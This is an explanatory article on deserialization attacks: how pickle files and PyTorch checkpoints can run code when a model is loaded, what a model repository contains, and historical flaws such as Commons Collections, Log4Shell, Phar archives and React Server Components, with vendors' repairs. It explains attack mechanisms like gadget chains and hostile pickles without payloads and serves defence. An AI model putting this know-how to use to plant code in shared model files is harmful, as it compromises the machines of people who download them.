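# Deserialization Attacks and the Safe Distribution of Model Weights

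## How opening a saved model can run code

A deserialization attack is a way of running code on someone else's computer by getting a program there to open a file. The file looks like stored data, such as a saved session, a cached record or a trained AI model. As the program converts the stored bytes back into a form it can use, it carries out instructions that the attacker placed among them. Attackers have used this method against ordinary business and web software for more than a decade. It matters to AI because people share trained models as files. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Using the weights requires opening the files that contain them, and the format that became standard for those files lets their author run code on the computer that opens them.

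### Values and instructions

A running program keeps its data in memory as linked objects, which are lost when the program stops. Serialization turns those objects into bytes that can be saved to disk or sent over a network. Deserialization turns the bytes back into objects.

Saving and loading a model is like taking a bookcase apart to move it, then rebuilding it at the new house from a sheet of paper. The sheet could list facts, such as five shelves, 80 centimetres wide, painted white. Or it could give steps, such as fetching the drill from the reader's shed, making a hole, and ringing the painter whose number is on the reader's fridge to give him instructions. Wrong facts would produce a crooked bookcase, but if the reader follows malicious steps without thinking, the person who wrote them can use almost anything in the reader's house.

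Roughly speaking, a file in JSON, a text format used across the web, contains facts, while a file in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, contains steps to carry out. Python's manual page *pickle* compares the two formats. By default, JSON can represent only some of Python's built-in types and no classes that programmers define themselves, whereas pickle can represent an enormous range of both. Reading untrusted JSON does not in itself let anyone run code, but reading an untrusted pickle does. The manual advises, "Only unpickle data you trust."

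*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides the formats for AI models into data-only and code-carrying ones. A data-only format, such as the newer weight formats safetensors and GGUF, can describe numbers and text but has no way to tell the program reading it to run code. A code-carrying format such as pickle holds instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can import and run code. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) ties a format's security to how much its operations can express. It places a few formats between the two groups because someone could abuse their operations in particular settings, though no real attack has turned up. Even a data-only format can be unsafe, since the program that reads the file may have bugs.

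### The pickle machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine", meaning software that carries out its own small set of instructions. The machine has no loops, conditionals or arithmetic. It performs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP.

The machine stores objects in two places. One is the stack, a pile where it adds and removes objects at the top. The other is the memo, a row of numbered slots for objects it will use more than once. To rebuild a saved list containing 3 and 5, the machine puts an empty list on the stack, puts 3 and then 5 on top of it, moves both numbers into the list, and stops. Whatever is then on top of the stack is the result, and none of these steps can cause harm.

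The danger comes from objects that the machine has no built-in instruction for, including any that a programmer has designed. To build these, it uses operations that Qin and colleagues group into three kinds: import, invoke and alter. An import operation takes the name of a function or class and fetches it from the Python software on the reader's computer. An invoke operation calls a callable (a function or class that a program can call) with some arguments and puts the result on the stack. An alter operation changes an existing object, for instance by adding entries to it or overwriting its settings.

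A pickle file can do harm by importing a module, calling a function or altering an object. Importing a module runs the code in it, as the security company Trail of Bits pointed out in 2021 in *Never a dill moment*, so an import can do harm before any function is called. Calling a function is the obvious route, because a normal Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands. Qin and colleagues note that a pickle can also alter objects outside the model that were part of the surrounding program before the file was opened.

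A hostile pickle can do harm even though the pickle machine lacks loops and arithmetic, because it can call code already on the victim's disk. The file needs to supply only names and arguments, so it need not contain a virus in the usual sense. In other languages, where no single function was as dangerous, attackers combined harmless-looking pieces of code into what they call gadget chains. The calls run while the pickle is loading, so checking the loaded result for anything suspicious is too late.

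### A convenience first

Pickle has these capabilities because they solve legitimate problems for programmers who want to save an object today and load it next year.

Pickle stores functions and classes by name, without their code. According to the manual, this is deliberate, so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class or add a feature to it and still load objects that an older version saved. Invocation lets the designer of a class specify which function should rebuild its objects and with what arguments, which suits objects that cannot be restored from a plain copy of their contents. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose saved form amounts to a file name plus the function that reads weights from that file. Old pickles also stay readable because Python's developers add instructions to the machine and never remove any, so anyone trying to secure the machine has a growing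 list of instructions to deal with.

Up to version 2.2, Python's unpickling code refused to call any function that nobody had marked as safe. Van Rossum and Peters (2003) removed these checks in *PEP 307*, a formal proposal for changing the language, because no one had ever done the audit needed to show that they worked, and bugs in the existing code made them easy to bypass. They called the feature "a false sense of security" and argued that "it is better to know that you are using an insecure protocol". They replaced the checks with a warning against unpickling data from untrusted or unauthenticated sources.

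That decision was honest and, given their resources, probably right, but it left readers to rely entirely on their own judgement about whom to trust.

The programme entry for *Sour Pickles*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 4 August 2011, already described the running of arbitrary functions as "a known capability" and objected only to the lack of a public guide to exploiting it. The speakers' firm, SensePost, reported afterwards in *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* that they had released two tools and shown bugs in a programming library, a security product, typical web applications, peer-to-peer software and a version of Red Hat's Linux. Kellas and colleagues date the publicity about pickle's dangers from that year. The maintainers had issued their own warning eight years earlier. None of SensePost's targets was a machine-learning model, and there was little reason to include one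 in 2011.

### How PyTorch carried pickle into machine learning

Most researchers build models in PyTorch. Its two basic functions for saving and loading files are thin wrappers around pickle, as Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Saving and Loading Models*. The function torch.save pickles an object to disk, and torch.load unpickles it. The object can be a whole model, a tensor (a grid of numbers) or a dictionary of various objects.

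PyTorch's developers chose pickle deliberately. PyTorch's predecessor, Torch, used Lua and had a serialization format that its developers wrote from scratch. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, relying on pickle brought robust saving that fits Python's standards, but it gave the developers less control and produced files that Lua cannot read. The reply does not mention security. Trail of Bits agreed that pickle has clear advantages, since it comes with Python, handles custom objects, and lets researchers pause and resume training runs.

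A PyTorch user can save a model in two ways. Saving the entire model takes the least code, according to PyTorch's *saving and loading models for inference*, but it ties the file to the exact classes and folder layout in use when it was saved. The recommended way is to save only the "state dict", a dictionary that pairs the names of each layer's parameters with their values. PyTorch now describes loading an entire model as a legacy use.

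It would be natural to suppose that a state dict, being names and numbers, escapes the problem. It does not, and the reason lies in how PyTorch lays out a checkpoint, the saved file that holds a model's weights. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a ZIP archive. Inside it, a folder holds the raw numbers, which make up nearly all of the file's bulk and can do nothing by themselves. Beside the folder sits one pickle file with the rest of the saved object. To make sense of the numbers, the loader has to run that pickle. An honest publisher's pickle will do nothing except reassemble a dictionary, but the format would have allowed it to do more, and the reader cannot tell from the file's name or size which kind has arrived. (Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default restricts what a pickle may call during loading.)

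Trail of Bits reported this to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. None of the machine-learning libraries it had inspected limited what a pickle could call. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure other people's models were trustworthy. Trail of Bits thought this inadequate, partly because many users have no background in computing, let alone security, and partly because an attacker could insert malicious code into a legitimate model whose published source code looked clean.

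Trail of Bits had the stronger argument in that exchange. The maintainers gave essentially the same answer that van Rossum and Peters had given in 2003, but the circumstances had changed. A programmer who reloads objects saved by her own program can easily follow the advice to unpickle only trusted data. By 2021, people routinely downloaded models from strangers, and some libraries fetched models automatically.

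Pickle is still widely used. Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, and repositories that offered only pickles drew over 400 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found that 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 relied on pickle. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the earlier sample included popular repositories of every age and the later one only new ones. They are consistent with most new publishers having moved to other formats while old files stay in heavy use. Even among the new repositories, one pickle-based model from OpenAI had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

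### What is in a model repository

A checkpoint usually comes with other files. On a model hub, a public site that hosts models for download, each model has a repository, which is in effect a shared folder. A program uses most of the files in it when loading the model. Names and details vary, but the repository for a language model published for Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library is laid out roughly as follows.

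The loader first reads the configuration, usually a JSON file called config.json, which records the kind of network, the number of layers, their width and so on. The file holds only values, but these determine which code runs next. The loader uses them to pick the matching class in the library and build the network's structure, without the trained weights.

Sometimes the library has no matching class, typically because the design is new. The publisher can then include Python files that define the network and point to them in the configuration. If the user has agreed to run code from the repository, the loader imports and executes those files, running the publisher's code directly rather than through deserialization.

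The loader then reads the weights into the model. Publishers often split a large model over several files and add an index showing which file holds each tensor. If the files are safetensors, the loader copies numbers into memory. If they are pickles, it executes the pickle's instructions. Many repositories contain both formats because publishers who convert to safetensors often keep the old pickle for older software. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from these mixed repositories, where the user's safety depends on which format the loader opens.

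The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that a language model operates on. Its files are mostly vocabulary lists and splitting rules in JSON, which the loader turns into lookup tables, though an unusual tokenizer may also include Python code. Someone who tampered with a vocabulary list could not make code run, but could change what the model receives when a user types a sentence.

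A chat model also needs a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation as the model's input text and marks who said what. The loader reads the template as text along with the tokenizer's settings. The template runs later, each time an application prepares a conversation, so monitoring only the loading step will not detect it running. The rest is mostly a description page for human readers, a licence, and a file of default settings for generating text. A GGUF file packs weights, settings and chat template together, so a single file may still contain several of these components.

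Choosing a data-only format for the weights therefore settles the matter for the weights and for nothing else in the folder.

### The hub and its owner

Hugging Face runs the largest of these hubs. It has more than 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Nvidia's chief executive in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A year earlier, Kellas and colleagues put the number of models at over 1.8 million.

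According to the announcement of 3 September 2026, Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion and will keep the platform open to every model builder. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the sale was still waiting for regulators, with completion planned for the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is one of the authorities asking questions, and its officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). For now, Hugging Face is a separate company in which Nvidia already holds an investment.

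The officials are concerned about competition, but the same concentration also affects security. Whoever runs the hub decides which scans uploads go through, what warnings visitors see and what is required to open an account under a given name.

### Three questions about a downloaded model

Someone about to use a downloaded model can ask whether the file is safe to open, whether it is really the publisher's file, and whether the model behaves well. People use the word "safe" for all three, and easily mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another.

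Whether a model file is safe to open depends on its format, the loader and the accompanying code, not on who made it. An impostor can upload a safetensors file that runs no code when opened, under a name that resembles a famous laboratory's. Signatures and records of origin help establish who published a file, but they do not show that its contents are safe. If an intruder has got into a publisher's build system, the publisher may sign a file that contains hostile code, and the signature will still be genuine.

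A model can lack safeguards against harmful requests even when its file is safe to open and its source is genuine. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed these safeguards. Many of these models are labelled accurately and come from the people who claim to have made them. Their weights can be stored in a valid data-only file, because the format stores altered numbers as well as it stores the originals.

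Trail of Bits warned that code that runs while a model loads can change the model, even differently on different machines. If a file is unsafe to open, earlier tests of the model's behavior may therefore not apply to the model that is loaded. No file format, restricted loader, scanner or signature can establish that a model behaves well, so even when a file is safe to open, finding that out requires testing the model itself.

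## How data files were used to attack Java, .NET, PHP, Ruby and Python software

Like Python with pickle, Java, .NET, PHP and Ruby each have a built-in format that saves live objects and rebuilds them later. Attackers have used all of these formats against the programs that read them. They have also broken into programs through data that looks much safer, such as JSON, log entries and pictures.

The publicly known attacks fall into five classes, depending on the mistake in the receiving program. The program may rebuild objects from the language's own format, let a text file choose which types of object to build, or evaluate text as an expression. It may also deserialize something during an ordinary file operation, or mishandle a malformed file that contains no instructions.

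### Native object formats and gadget chains

A serialized Java object is less powerful than a pickle, which can call almost any function by name. The Java file can only specify classes and the values of their fields. Java then builds the objects and runs whatever code the designer of each class wrote for restoring them. That code is usually harmless, so an attacker has to find several pieces of it that do harm when combined, known as a gadget chain.

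In an imaginary office, every clerk follows a sensible standing instruction. The post clerk opens each parcel and passes the contents to the department on the label. When a folder arrives with a page missing, the records clerk asks the print room for the page described on the slip inside. The print room prints the page and sends anything headed "Safety notice" to the caretaker, who pins it to the front door. An outsider who knows these habits can post a folder with a missing page and a slip describing a safety notice that directs customers to an address in another town. The staff will then put that notice on the front door by following their instructions correctly, without the outsider entering the building.

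The clerks correspond to classes already installed on the victim's machine, and the parcel to the serialized object.

A Java program normally states which type of object it expects, and Java rejects anything else, but this check comes too late to stop an attack. Eckenfels and Gregory explain in *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability* that by the time Java compares the object with the expected type, it has already built the object's parts and run the code that restores them.

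CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, said in its advisory *Apache Commons Collections Java library insecurely deserializes data* (2015) that hostile data can make a program construct any class on its classpath (the code available to it), even if the program never uses that class. An attacker can therefore compromise a server through a library that the server's programmers have never heard of and that was installed only because another library depends on it.

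The severity of a deserialization flaw is hard to judge from one program alone, because it can depend on what other software is installed. Luxembourg's incident-response centre, CIRCL, lists a flaw in a glossary plugin for WordPress, the PHP software behind many websites, that lets an administrator inject objects of their choosing. The plugin contains no known chain, so the flaw has no effect unless the site has another plugin or theme that supplies one.

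### Commons Collections, 2015

On 28 January 2015, Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff gave a talk called "Marshalling Pickles" at the AppSec California security conference. They showed how to run commands on a machine whose Java software accepted serialized objects from untrusted sources. Frohoff also published a tool with ready-made chains built from classes in three popular Java libraries, Groovy, Spring and Apache Commons Collections. Commons Collections provides extra data structures, such as specialised lists and lookup tables, and many Java programs include it. One of its classes transforms an object by calling a method whose name is stored as data. This is useful to programmers, but it also lets an attacker who controls the data choose which method is called at the end of a chain.

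Little happened for more than nine months. Groovy's maintainers fixed their part during the year, as InfoQ's *Remotely Exploitable Java Zero Day Exploits through Deserialization* notes, but nobody told the Apache Commons team. Eckenfels and Gregory, who wrote for that team, say the researchers had thought it unnecessary because the library's classes were not to blame and fixing them would not make deserialization safe. The talk was also about a weakness in Java generally, so no particular company had much reason to act, which probably explains some of the delay.

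On 6 November 2015, Stephen Breen of Foxglove Security published attacks on five products. Oracle's WebLogic, IBM's WebSphere and Red Hat's JBoss are servers that run companies' business applications. Jenkins builds and tests software, and OpenNMS monitors networks. All five accepted serialized objects and could load classes from Commons Collections. InfoQ's reporter ran the demonstration code and confirmed that it worked against version 3.2.1 of the library. He judged the attack to be as powerful as a notorious 2014 flaw in Struts, another Java library, but harder to carry out. He also thought it would probably work in many more places than anyone had yet found.

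In the attack on WebSphere, the server received its messages as XML, a text format. The XML contained a serialized Java object in encoded form, which the server unpacked and rebuilt. A company that used XML for everything it sent over the network could therefore still have been exposed.

The January talk had already contained the working method. The November post added a list of products that large organizations were running, and the response came quickly. CloudBees, a main sponsor of Jenkins, told users to turn off the Jenkins remote command interface at once. CERT/CC issued its advisory on 13 November, and by the end of the month it listed IBM, Jenkins, Oracle and the telephone-systems maker Unify as affected. CERT/CC knew of no full solution. Apache released versions of the library that would not rebuild the dangerous classes by default.

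Eckenfels and Gregory acknowledged that the release could achieve little. They wrote that the chain through Commons Collections was not the only one, and that fixing known chains might only start "a Whack-a-Mole game". Changing the library would block that chain, but applications would still deserialize data from anyone, and attackers could exploit other combinations of classes. The remedy was to redesign applications so that they no longer accepted complex serialized objects from untrusted senders.

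The official numbering followed Apache's view of whose flaw it was. According to Apache Commons, the library never received a CVE number, the public identifier for a specific software flaw, although products from Oracle, Red Hat and others did. That seems to place the fault correctly, since the danger arose from applications that rebuilt objects sent by strangers. But it was less helpful for getting systems fixed. Attackers already had working chains, and disabling those chains gave operators time to redesign their servers, which no one could do in a week.

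In *Object Lessons*, a later conference talk drawing on more than 200,000 application security scans, Jarrett called it the biggest vulnerability of 2015 "that didn't get a brand name".

CERT/CC adds that Lawrence and Frohoff had described the same weakness in Python and Ruby. In Python, an attack needs no gadget chain. One documented case involves vantage6, machine-learning software that lets several institutions train a model together without pooling their private data. CIRCL's *CWE 502* records that vantage6 used pickle by default to pass tasks around before version 4.0.0, which affected everyone who submitted tasks with the default setting. The record shows no known exploitation. Pickle was still a strange default for software whose users do not want to trust each other with their data.

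### Data that names its own type

JSON, XML and YAML are text formats, and a basic parser for any of them produces only numbers, strings and lists. Programmers often want to load objects too. For example, a drawing program that reloads a saved list of shapes has to distinguish circles from squares, so its programmer labels each shape in the file with the name of its class. The loader reads the label, finds the class and builds the object. If the loader accepts the name of any class on the machine, whoever writes the file chooses which classes are used, and a text file becomes nearly as dangerous as a native object format.

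In January 2013, the developers of Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed that a web request could contain YAML and that Ruby's YAML reader would build objects of whatever class the request named. Later that month, someone uploaded a malicious package to RubyGems.org, the public site where Ruby programmers share code. Each package included a description in YAML, and when the site's server read this one to identify what was in the package, the uploader's code ran on the server. The operators took the site down and spent the following days checking that nobody had altered the packages already there.

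DotNetNuke, a system for running websites, is a well-known .NET example. It stored a visitor's preferences as XML in a browser cookie, and the XML named the type of object to rebuild. Visitors can edit their own cookies, so an attacker could change that type. Patch Day Alert's *The same handful of mechanisms account for most of the catalog* classifies this 2017 flaw as one of the standard patterns behind exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers were still using .NET deserialization flaws in 2025, against Microsoft's SharePoint and Windows Server Update Services.

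JSON has no such labels, but programmers can add them. Wazuh, a free platform for detecting intruders, passed requests between its servers as JSON and converted some of the entries back into Python objects. GCVE's *CWE-502*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, reports that anyone able to insert an unchecked entry into a request could run code on a Wazuh server. The flaw affected versions from 4.4.0 until the developers fixed it in 4.9.1.

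Binary data can also name a class, as in the protocol that Apache ActiveMQ uses to carry messages between business programs. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Deserialization of Untrusted Data Capability Group*, attackers manipulated the class names to run commands, installed malware and cryptocurrency miners on Linux machines, and tried to deploy ransomware.

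These cases show that the name of a file format is not enough to judge whether a file is safe to load. "JSON" describes a file's syntax, but whether the file can cause code to run also depends on what the loader does with the strings in it.

### Text that a program evaluates

Log4Shell is the name given to a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep a record, or log, of what they have done. The flaw became public in December 2021. Log4j replaced certain marked phrases in a log entry, called lookups, with the values they referred to, such as the version of Java in use. It did this throughout the entry, including in any text that a stranger had written. One kind of lookup fetched its value from another computer, which the text could specify. An attacker could therefore name a computer they controlled, and it could return a value that made Java load and run code.

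Programs log much of what outsiders send them, including the usernames in failed login attempts and the text that identifies a visitor's browser. In the game Minecraft, typing a message into the chat was enough to trigger Log4Shell. The vulnerability received the maximum severity score of 10, and finding every affected machine was hard because Log4j often came bundled in other products whose owners had not chosen it. Commons Collections had spread in the same way.

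Log4Shell was so surprising because programmers think of logging as writing something down. Nobody had to load a file or open an attachment. The lookup was also a feature that Log4j's developers had added years before, and it worked as designed.

Attackers still find flaws of this kind. On 20 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using one in a web portal made by the business-software company SAP, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Critical VMware, Cisco, and Apache Flaws as Espionage Attacks Emerge* (2026). Here too, an outsider could supply the address for a lookup. The flaw had a severity score of only 6.5. Its official description mentions reading or changing information, but Onapsis, the firm that discovered it, said it could also lead to running code through deserialization. No public instructions for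 exploiting it existed, so the attackers had worked out the method independently.

Among the files in a model repository, the chat template comes closest to this class.

### Deserialization inside a file operation

By the mid-2010s, PHP programmers knew not to pass untrusted data to PHP's deserialization function, and reviewers could search a program for calls to that function and check each one. In August 2018, Sam Thomas of the security firm Secarma showed at the Black Hat conference that these checks could miss deserialization attacks.

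PHP has an archive format that packs a whole application into one file. An archive can include metadata, such as its version, which PHP stores in its native object format. When a program did almost anything with a path into such an archive, even checking whether a file existed or how large it was, PHP deserialized the metadata and rebuilt the objects in it. This triggered any gadget chain the attacker had prepared, even if the program itself never called a deserialization function.

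One of Thomas's examples was WordPress, where someone with permission to upload files and write posts could use the weakness to take over the server. The attacker had to place a file on the machine and influence a path that the program later examined. Many websites allow both because they accept pictures from users and then inspect them. PHP's developers ended the automatic rebuilding two years later, in version 8.0.

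A search of the source code for dangerous calls would have found nothing wrong in such a program. Reviewers of software that handles models have the same problem, because a function with a name like "load" or "inspect" may call pickle through several layers of other code.

### Parser flaws in formats that carry no code

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out its structure. Even when a format cannot name a class or call a function, the parser has to rely on some values in the file, such as the length of a section or the number of entries in a table. If it accepts a false value, it may write data past the end of the memory set aside for that data. This overwrites whatever the program stores in the adjacent memory, an error called memory corruption, and an attacker who arranges the excess data carefully can take control of the program.

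Attackers have used WebP pictures to exploit software, even though a WebP file holds colours and dimensions and has no instruction for running code. In September 2023, Apple's security team and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported a flaw in the standard library for displaying WebP pictures. A malformed picture could make the library write beyond the end of a table it used for decompression. Google, which maintains the library, confirmed that attackers were already using the flaw. Chrome, Firefox and many other programs contained the same library.

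A parser can also fail by doing too much work. XML lets an author define an abbreviation and use it inside the definition of another. With a few layers of these, a document smaller than one kilobyte can grow to about three gigabytes in a parser that expands every abbreviation in full, and the program runs out of memory. This makes the machine unavailable to its users but doesn't give the attacker control of it.

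Unlike the others, these parser flaws are mistakes that developers can correct without changing the file format. A native object format rebuilds whatever objects the file names because its designers intended it to, so there may be no single error to correct. Parser flaws are also the class that remains when a publisher moves model weights to a data-only format.

### New cases in 2025 and 2026

Flaws of this kind are still being found. React is a JavaScript library, originally from Meta, that a large share of websites use to build their pages. A newer feature, Server Components, moves part of that work from the visitor's browser to the website's server. On 29 November 2025, a researcher named Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in it to Meta, and React's developers published a fix on 3 December. *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025) explains that a stranger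 could send a single web request that ran code on the server when React deserialized it. The flaw was rated 10 out of 10 for severity. A site that supported Server Components could be vulnerable even if its programmers had written none of the functions that such requests were meant to reach.

CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), an advisory for the institutions of the European Union, attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialization. JavaScript's usual data format is JSON, but React's developers needed to send things that JSON cannot express, so they built a richer notation on top of it. The US government's record of the flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-55182*, notes that ransomware groups have used it.

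Eight days after the first announcement, *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025) disclosed further flaws in the same packages. One let a request send the server into an endless loop, another case of resource exhaustion. The developers noted that a critical flaw commonly leads researchers to examine the surrounding code and find others.

In 2026, attackers exploited a Java deserialization flaw in Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center, which companies use to run their firewalls. The flaw was caused by "insecure deserialization of a user-supplied Java byte stream" and could let an outsider without a password run code with full control of the device, according to *CVE-2026-20131 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure*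 reports that the gang had been using the flaw since 26 January, more than five weeks before Cisco disclosed it on 4 March. AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* describes how Amazon's security staff discovered this through decoy servers that they run to attract attackers.

The most recent case, from November 2026, closely resembles what Breen's post described eleven years earlier. Apache Roller, blogging software written in Java, accepts certain requests as XML, and it deserialized special extension types inside them before checking who had sent the request. Intruder's *CVE-2026-129448* (2026) quotes Apache's warning that switching off the XML feature in Roller's settings does not protect older versions, because they deserialize the request before reading the setting.

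### How common the attacks are

MITRE, a US non-profit organization, maintains a catalogue of types of software weakness, in which deserialization of untrusted data is CWE-502. It ranks 15th in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from 16th the year before, and has appeared in every edition since 2019. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces no newer list as of its latest item, dated 28 October.

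That ranking combines how often a weakness turns up in published flaws with how severe those flaws are on average. Weaknesses rank rather differently by how often attackers are known to exploit them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks them by their number of entries in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that CISA has confirmed attackers are using. CWE-502 comes fifth, with 11 of the 182 flaws counted from June 2024 to June 2025. The security company Cyble counted 14 deserialization flaws among those added to the catalogue in calendar year 2025, the second-highest total for any weakness.

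The network-security company Aviatrix found 64 deserialization flaws among the 1,612 entries made in the whole catalogue up to 5 June 2026. That is 5.2% of the 1,236 entries with a recorded type of weakness, and the true count may be higher because the rest could not be classified. Memory-safety errors, which include the WebP flaw, accounted for 379 entries. Many of those errors have nothing to do with reading files, but their number is a reason not to assume that a format is harmless because it carries no code.

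CISA's review of the catalogue for 2024 and 2025 found that 41.5% of entries belong to types of weakness that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019 (summarised in Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). The agency wants software makers to remove whole classes of flaw during development, instead of leaving customers to patch one instance after another.

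The catalogue is a poor guide to the danger from model files, though. Aviatrix calculates that 60.6% of the entries are flaws that anyone can reach over a network without logging in, as with React, Cisco and Roller, whereas a hostile model relies on the victim to download and open it. The catalogue also lists only flaws with a CVE number. Python's manual documents that loading a pickle can run code, so an attack that uses this behavior exploits no flaw in Python and can succeed repeatedly without adding an entry.

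## Which repairs held and which had to be repeated

Vendors have repaired deserialization flaws in six main ways. Each requires somebody to know something in advance, such as every dangerous piece of code on the machine, every kind of object a program should accept, or just a secret key. How long a repair lasted has depended largely on whether anyone could have this information.

### The dispute over fault

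Before choosing a repair, vendors had to decide whose software was broken. In November 2015, after the attacks through Commons Collections, they disagreed.

Apache said the applications were at fault. The German software company codecentric agreed, and its *Comment on the so-called security vulnerability in Apache Commons Collections* (2015) lists three conditions for an attack. The library must be on the classpath, the application must build objects from incoming data without first checking their type, and strangers must be able to send it that data. Many harmless applications meet the first condition. codecentric also asked readers to be fair to the volunteers who maintain such libraries, and admitted that "Apache Commons Collections is unsafe" was a much easier explanation than the true one.

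CERT/CC described the library itself as vulnerable. Its advisory named two affected versions and listed the Apache Software Foundation, Oracle and IBM as affected vendors.

If the library is at fault, its maintainers can change it once, and everyone who installs the update gets the repair. If the applications are at fault, each application's developers have to find where it deserializes outside data, then remove that step or restrict what it accepts. Library maintainers need to know which of their classes an attacker could use, while application developers need to know which classes their application legitimately receives.

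In practice, both repairs went ahead, and CERT/CC told developers to redesign their applications as well as update the library. 

### Removing gadgets from libraries

To remove gadgets, a library's maintainers have to recognise code that could serve in an attack, including attacks that nobody has yet put together.

Sayar, Bartel and colleagues (2022), in *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities*, measured how well the repairs had worked. They took 19 published attacks from Frohoff's tool, all of which run code on the victim's machine. Together, the attacks use 14 libraries. They downloaded every available version of those libraries, 1,410 files in all, and 147 versions of the software that runs Java programs. They then tried the attacks on different combinations in 256,515 runs.

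The tool's documentation greatly understated the problem. For the commons-beanutils library, it listed one version with gadgets, but the experiments found 14 more. Developers had introduced most gadgets through ordinary maintenance. In eight of the 14 libraries they had added a class, and in the others they had made a class serializable, added a method or changed a class from private to public. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to any of these changes.

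Developers removed gadgets from eight of the 14 libraries, and the other six had no patch. (The study's abstract gives the unpatched share as 37.5%, which does not match that count.) Some of the removals were accidental. Clojure's developers, for example, removed a package for unrelated reasons. Removal took from a few months to almost 12 years, and nearly six years on average. The 2015 repair to Commons Collections changed one of the four gadgets that a well-known attack used from the library. This broke that attack, but other attacks could still use the remaining three.

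Schneider points out in *Deserialization Vulnerabilities* that some of the most useful gadgets are in Java's own standard code, which every Java program needs. Maintainers therefore cannot simply delete them.

Updates also help only those who install them. In November 2016, a year after Apache's release, an attacker took over about 2,000 computers at San Francisco's transport agency through a Java deserialization flaw. *A Java Serialization Vulnerability* links the attack to the Commons Collections weakness.

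### What vendors chose to do

Sayar and colleagues also studied repairs to the applications. They searched MITRE's database for Java deserialization flaws, read all 104 results and kept the 95 that described a real flaw in an application. They could work out what the vendor had done about 58 of these.

| Vendor's response | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Disabled serialization or deserialization | 11 |
| Added an allowlist | 11 |
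| Added a denylist | 10 |
| Added checks to particular classes | 8 |
| Upgraded a library | 7 |
| Restricted access to a port | 4 |
| Disabled a protocol | 3 |
| Did nothing, because the product had reached the end of its life | 3 |
| Changed a setting | 1 |

Only the first response stops the program from deserializing hostile data altogether. Upgrading a library is weaker. Atlassian fixed one flaw in Bamboo, its software for building and testing programs, by upgrading a library, then had to add both an allowlist and a denylist when another flaw appeared.

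For 13 of the 58 flaws, the vendor offered only a workaround, such as blocking a port, and left the code unchanged. The flaw can return when someone installs the software on a new machine and forgets the workaround. The researchers could not analyse another 37 flaws, nearly all because the code was not public, so commercial vendors may have behaved differently.

### Denylists

Suppose a nursery tries to keep peanuts out by sending parents a list of every snack that contains them. Someone has to update the list whenever a shop stocks a new brand, and a child may bring that brand in before it is added.

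A software denylist blocks only the threats it lists, and attackers actively look for others. But Seacord (2017) notes in *Combating Java Deserialization Vulnerabilities with Look-Ahead Object Input Streams (LAOIS)* that a denylist can stop a specific threat quickly, with the least risk of breaking anything else. That makes it attractive to a vendor whose customers are under attack.

Oracle relied on denylists for years to protect WebLogic, starting in November 2015 with CVE-2015-4852, the flaw described in Breen's post. Oracle said an attacker could exploit it over a network without a password.

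The next flaw, CVE-2016-0638, came in April 2016. Oracle's filter covered the usual ways WebLogic received objects, but the security company Tenable found a class in WebLogic that deserialized data by itself, outside the filter. Two years later Oracle patched CVE-2018-2628, and researchers found ways around that patch too. DZone's *Oracle WebLogic RCE Deserialization Vulnerability (CVE-2018-2628)* calls these bypasses inevitable because Oracle had used a denylist.

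In January 2020, Oracle fixed CVE-2020-2555, a flaw involving a data-storage library called Coherence. Jang Nguyen, who had reported the flaw, wrote in March that the fix was incomplete, according to Tenable's *CVE-2020-2883*. Oracle patched the bypass of its first fix on 14 April. On 30 April it urged customers to install that month's patches "without delay", because it had received reports of attempts to exploit flaws it had just fixed.

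One version of WebLogic loaded 874 library files by default, and a new combination of classes from any of them could get past Oracle's blocklist. Oracle also kept different lists for different versions. In October 2020 it blocked some classes in one version but not in another that had the same flaw, and it corrected the omission three months later under a new CVE number. Between April 2016 and January 2023, Oracle dealt with at least 13 more flaws with CVE numbers in the way WebLogic rebuilt Java objects.

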